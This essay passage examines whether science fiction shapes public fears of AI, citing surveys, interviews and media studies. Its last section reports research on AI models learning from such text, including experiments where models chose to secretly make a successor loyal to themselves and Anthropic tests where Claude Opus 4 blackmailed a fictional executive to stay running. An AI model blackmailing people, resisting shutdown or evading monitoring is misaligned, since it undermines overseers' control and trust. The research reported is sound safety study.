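The survey gives little evidence of where these ideas came from. When the researchers asked people to describe AI in their own words, a quarter of the answers mentioned robots, perhaps partly because of films. Only 14 people mentioned fiction. The works they named were all films or television series, led by *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* with six mentions and *The Terminator* with two. Nobody named *Frankenstein*. The best-known surveys and experiments cover science fiction in general or recent films, and none measures the effect of the Golem or Talos separately, so we can only guess whether those two stories had any influence.

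### Does science fiction frighten its audience?

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to a real test in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarised on Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Some of the questions called these weapons "killer robots". They also asked which popular science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards.

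Neither the label nor the early reminder of science fiction changed opinion in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, especially if the film questions came first.

The effect of the reminder is the best evidence here that fiction changes attitudes, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. They didn't control who had watched the films, so the fans may have differed from other people in other ways. The reminder also affected only a small group, and it changed their views on weapons policy, not whether they expected AI to escape control. Few people in the sample gave science fiction as a reason for their fears. Carpenter concludes that campaigners against these weapons are channelling a fear the public already has.

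Other surveys have found that fans of science fiction like AI more than other people do. In a March 2020 survey of 1,900 American adults, described by the University of Delaware, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more effort to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. Preliminary results in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* also link seeing more robot films with more positive attitudes to robots.

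These results are compatible with Young and Carpenter's, because someone can want AI in hospitals but not in weapons. They may only show that people who like technology watch films about it. But frightening stories might also make technology more attractive. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) argues that stories in the tradition of *Frankenstein* warn against AI but promise an exciting future much more strongly. Its best example is the metaverse, an immersive virtual world that Mark Zuckerberg has spent billions of dollars trying to build. The idea comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, which depicts a metaverse few readers would want to live in.

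Fiction's influence on the people who build AI may matter more than its influence on the public. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that most AI stories are by and for young white men, and that this directly influences AI researchers and their work. If she is right, a survey of the general public would largely miss this effect.

### Easier to picture, but not to believe

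Surveys usually ask what people fear or expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) also asked students to describe the worst and best futures with AI that they could imagine, however unlikely. The students said separately what they thought would happen. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology, half of them before ChatGPT came out and half afterwards.

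Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Only eight said it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those eight had also mentioned it. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but said it had still influenced him. The students could describe terrible futures vividly, often just by naming a film, but their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. Many of these descriptions were of ordinary life with better healthcare and a robot to wash the dishes.

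Yet most of them didn't expect the films to come true. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic, six thought it was entirely unrealistic, and most of the others thought it held some truth but exaggerated heavily. They typically put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. A few became more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided.

So fiction affected what these students could picture much more than what they predicted. They were young, educated and from one city, and people often misjudge what has influenced them. But the difference helps explain how films can come up so often in conversations about AI without determining what people believe.

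### Films, news and experience

The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films. They had used AI themselves, and worried more about misinformation and jobs. Some thought a fluent chatbot made the old films look less far-fetched, while others thought it showed how much the films exaggerated.

The British survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how people respond to real incidents or to warnings from AI companies. By late 2026, someone who had never seen a robot film could fear a loss of control because of the attack on Hugging Face, or because the head of an AI company had called for a slowdown. To separate these causes, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same question before and after such news, and know what they watched and read.

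Journalists have mixed science fiction into their coverage of AI. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began to discuss AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. In a thesis on three major American newspapers and a cable news network, Obozintsev found that "Frankenstein's monster" or "runaway science" was one of the two most common ways to present AI, but that most reports were positive.

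### Is Japan different?

People often say that the Japanese fear robots less because they grew up with stories about friendlier ones. The usual example is Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that began in the 1950s. His maker rejects him and sells him to a circus, but unlike Frankenstein's creature, he goes on to protect people.

Cave and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in Japan and South Korea were much more positive about AI as a friend. This is weak evidence about whether they expect to keep control of AI, since someone could want a robot companion and still expect AI to become dangerous. Stories also may not have caused the difference, because countries differ in how many robots their factories use, how many old people need care, and how much people trust the government. A better test would compare people within Japan who grew up with different stories.

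National comparisons are also difficult because people in so many countries watch the same films and series. The Budapest students talked about *The Matrix*, *I, Robot* and *Black Mirror*, and none of them mentioned a Hungarian work.

Governments tell similar stories. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a comparison of policy documents from China, France, Germany and the United States. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, though their plans for it reflected different politics and cultures. National folklore is unlikely to be the main reason for a belief in inevitability that appears in all four countries.

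### Distraction or useful warning?

Some critics think stories of rebellion draw attention to the wrong dangers. *ANU Reporter*, the Australian National University's magazine, argues that humanlike killer robots are the least of our problems. It points instead to armed drones and ordinary software that people trusted too much. In Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, for example, automated data-matching led officials to pursue tens of thousands of people for debts they didn't owe.

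Vicsek and Pinter add that people who associate AI risk with machine uprisings a century or two away may feel little urgency about any problem with AI. Biased algorithms and lost jobs are more immediate, but they are harder to turn into memorable films. People may also dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, in which case the stories would make them less afraid than they should be.

The case for the stories is that people can't prepare for something they can't imagine. Some of the students used films as thought experiments about dependence and control. A story can also make a mechanism easy to grasp. Anyone who has seen the sorcerer's apprentice fail to stop his broom can understand the danger of a machine that follows its instructions exactly.

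Attention to one danger may not have to come at the expense of another. The robo-debt scheme and an escaped AI agent both involve people relying on a system without checking it well enough, and some of the same precautions would help with both. But a government has limited staff and money, and might spend them on a dramatic risk because voters can picture it. The interviews weren't designed to show which effect is larger.

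### Does a belief in doom cause fatalism?

In the British survey, 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said the technology would advance whatever anyone did. Others said companies would ignore them, politicians never listened, or they were too old. This sense of powerlessness was unrelated to which of the eight hopes and fears respondents had heard of. That counts against the idea that stories of an uprising caused it. Much of it seems to have come from a reasonable belief that one person can do little about a large industry.

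Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed three texts, one each from people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and critics of AI's present harms. They argue that all three outlooks treat AI's course as more or less fixed, and so leave governments with fewer options. People who fear extinction want central control, those who want to speed AI up reject regulation, and some critics of present harms consider reform futile.

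Two of the three texts fit this description poorly. MIRI, whose *The Problem* represents the first group, wants an international "off switch", which would be pointless if nobody could change the outcome. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which published the third text, says people can refuse to build harmful systems. Both organizations make dire predictions about the present course, but they also insist that people can change it.

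Fatalism is more likely to follow from a belief that catastrophe is certain whatever people do. Dario Amodei calls this "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay quoted in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*. If people's despair can bring about a catastrophe, then their efforts could have helped to prevent it, so it wasn't strictly inevitable. But the belief is self-fulfilling only if a great many people, or a few powerful ones, give up, because one person's despair usually changes almost nothing.

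Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also make people work harder, as with Borretti's executive, who races to build it first.

### Why a story's age proves nothing

The fear of artificial beings is very old. In a report on AI narratives, the Royal Society traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, from around 800 BC. Some people think so many generations must have sensed something true, while others think a fear this old must be a superstition.

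City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* takes the second view. It mocks Nick Bostrom's machine with the goal of making endless paperclips as "very early science fiction indeed", taken straight from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a poem of 1797. Even if Bostrom had copied the poem, that wouldn't make his argument wrong. Refuting it would require showing that developers can reliably specify what they want, or that a machine with a badly chosen goal couldn't do much harm.

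Bayes' theorem makes the general point precisely. Let $D$ be the claim that advanced AI is dangerous and $S$ the existence of old stories about dangerous creations. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(\text{not } D \mid S)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the stories would be if AI were dangerous with how likely they would be if it were safe. The people who first told them knew nothing about neural networks, so the dangers of neural networks can't have influenced them. Writers also need conflict, as several of the Budapest students pointed out, and a robot that does its job well makes a dull plot. The stories would therefore probably exist in either case, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds of danger don't change.

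People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. They also told stories about potions that made people immortal, which nobody has managed to make. Nobody could have predicted from the age of the stories which would come true.

Failed predictions are a little more informative. Oxford University Press (2018) describes how newspapers in the years after the Second World War warned that the first computers might turn people into "degenerate serfs" or cause them to die out. They found a pilot version of a machine designed by Alan Turing "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Those computers didn't take over, which is a good reason to distrust confident journalists. But it is weak evidence about present AI, because the early machines couldn't write software or break into another company's servers.

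### When the audience is an AI model

Stories might affect AI even if they had no effect on people, because language models learn from text that includes those stories. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorem about shutdown, warned that training a model to predict essays about how powerful AI will have bad goals may make it more likely to adopt such goals. He has since said the problem is still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

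Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters), varying only the training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative mentions of other intelligent beings such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the third and fourth, they added many artificial documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

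The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not like those in the second.

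| What the model read | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training a model on documents about well-behaved AI made it behave better, even in situations the documents didn't cover, and the effect lasted through post-training. When both models had been through the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

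The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by only six percentage points, from 45% to 51%, and not at all in the other situations. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so both rates may reflect little more than guessing. After post-training, that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text, although documents added only late in training left a lasting increase. The filtered model provides better evidence that ordinary writing about AI has a bad influence, since its rate fell to 31% without any good examples.

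This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed news and safety research as well as stories, and the artificial documents included research papers and lectures alongside science fiction. The models were also far too weak to act as agents, so they could only choose between written options. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat each training run and measure how much the results vary by chance.

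Anthropic attributes the behaviour of a much more capable model to similar text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits the tests in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic believes that Claude first picked this up from online writing in which AI is evil and wants to keep itself running. The company retrained its models on examples of correct actions, ethical reasoning and positive portrayals of AI, and says later versions never blackmailed anyone in the tests.

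The success of this training doesn't prove that evil robots in the earlier text caused the blackmail, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. The earlier text also included human blackmailers, and Anthropic's researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options. Still, the result is consistent with Tice and colleagues' finding that good examples help.

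People can keep writing warnings about AI even if those warnings could make it more dangerous, because developers decide what their models are trained on. In the experiment, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, which a model could hardly learn from text that never mentioned the possibility. Tice and colleagues see a case for removing some material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when they are monitoring it.
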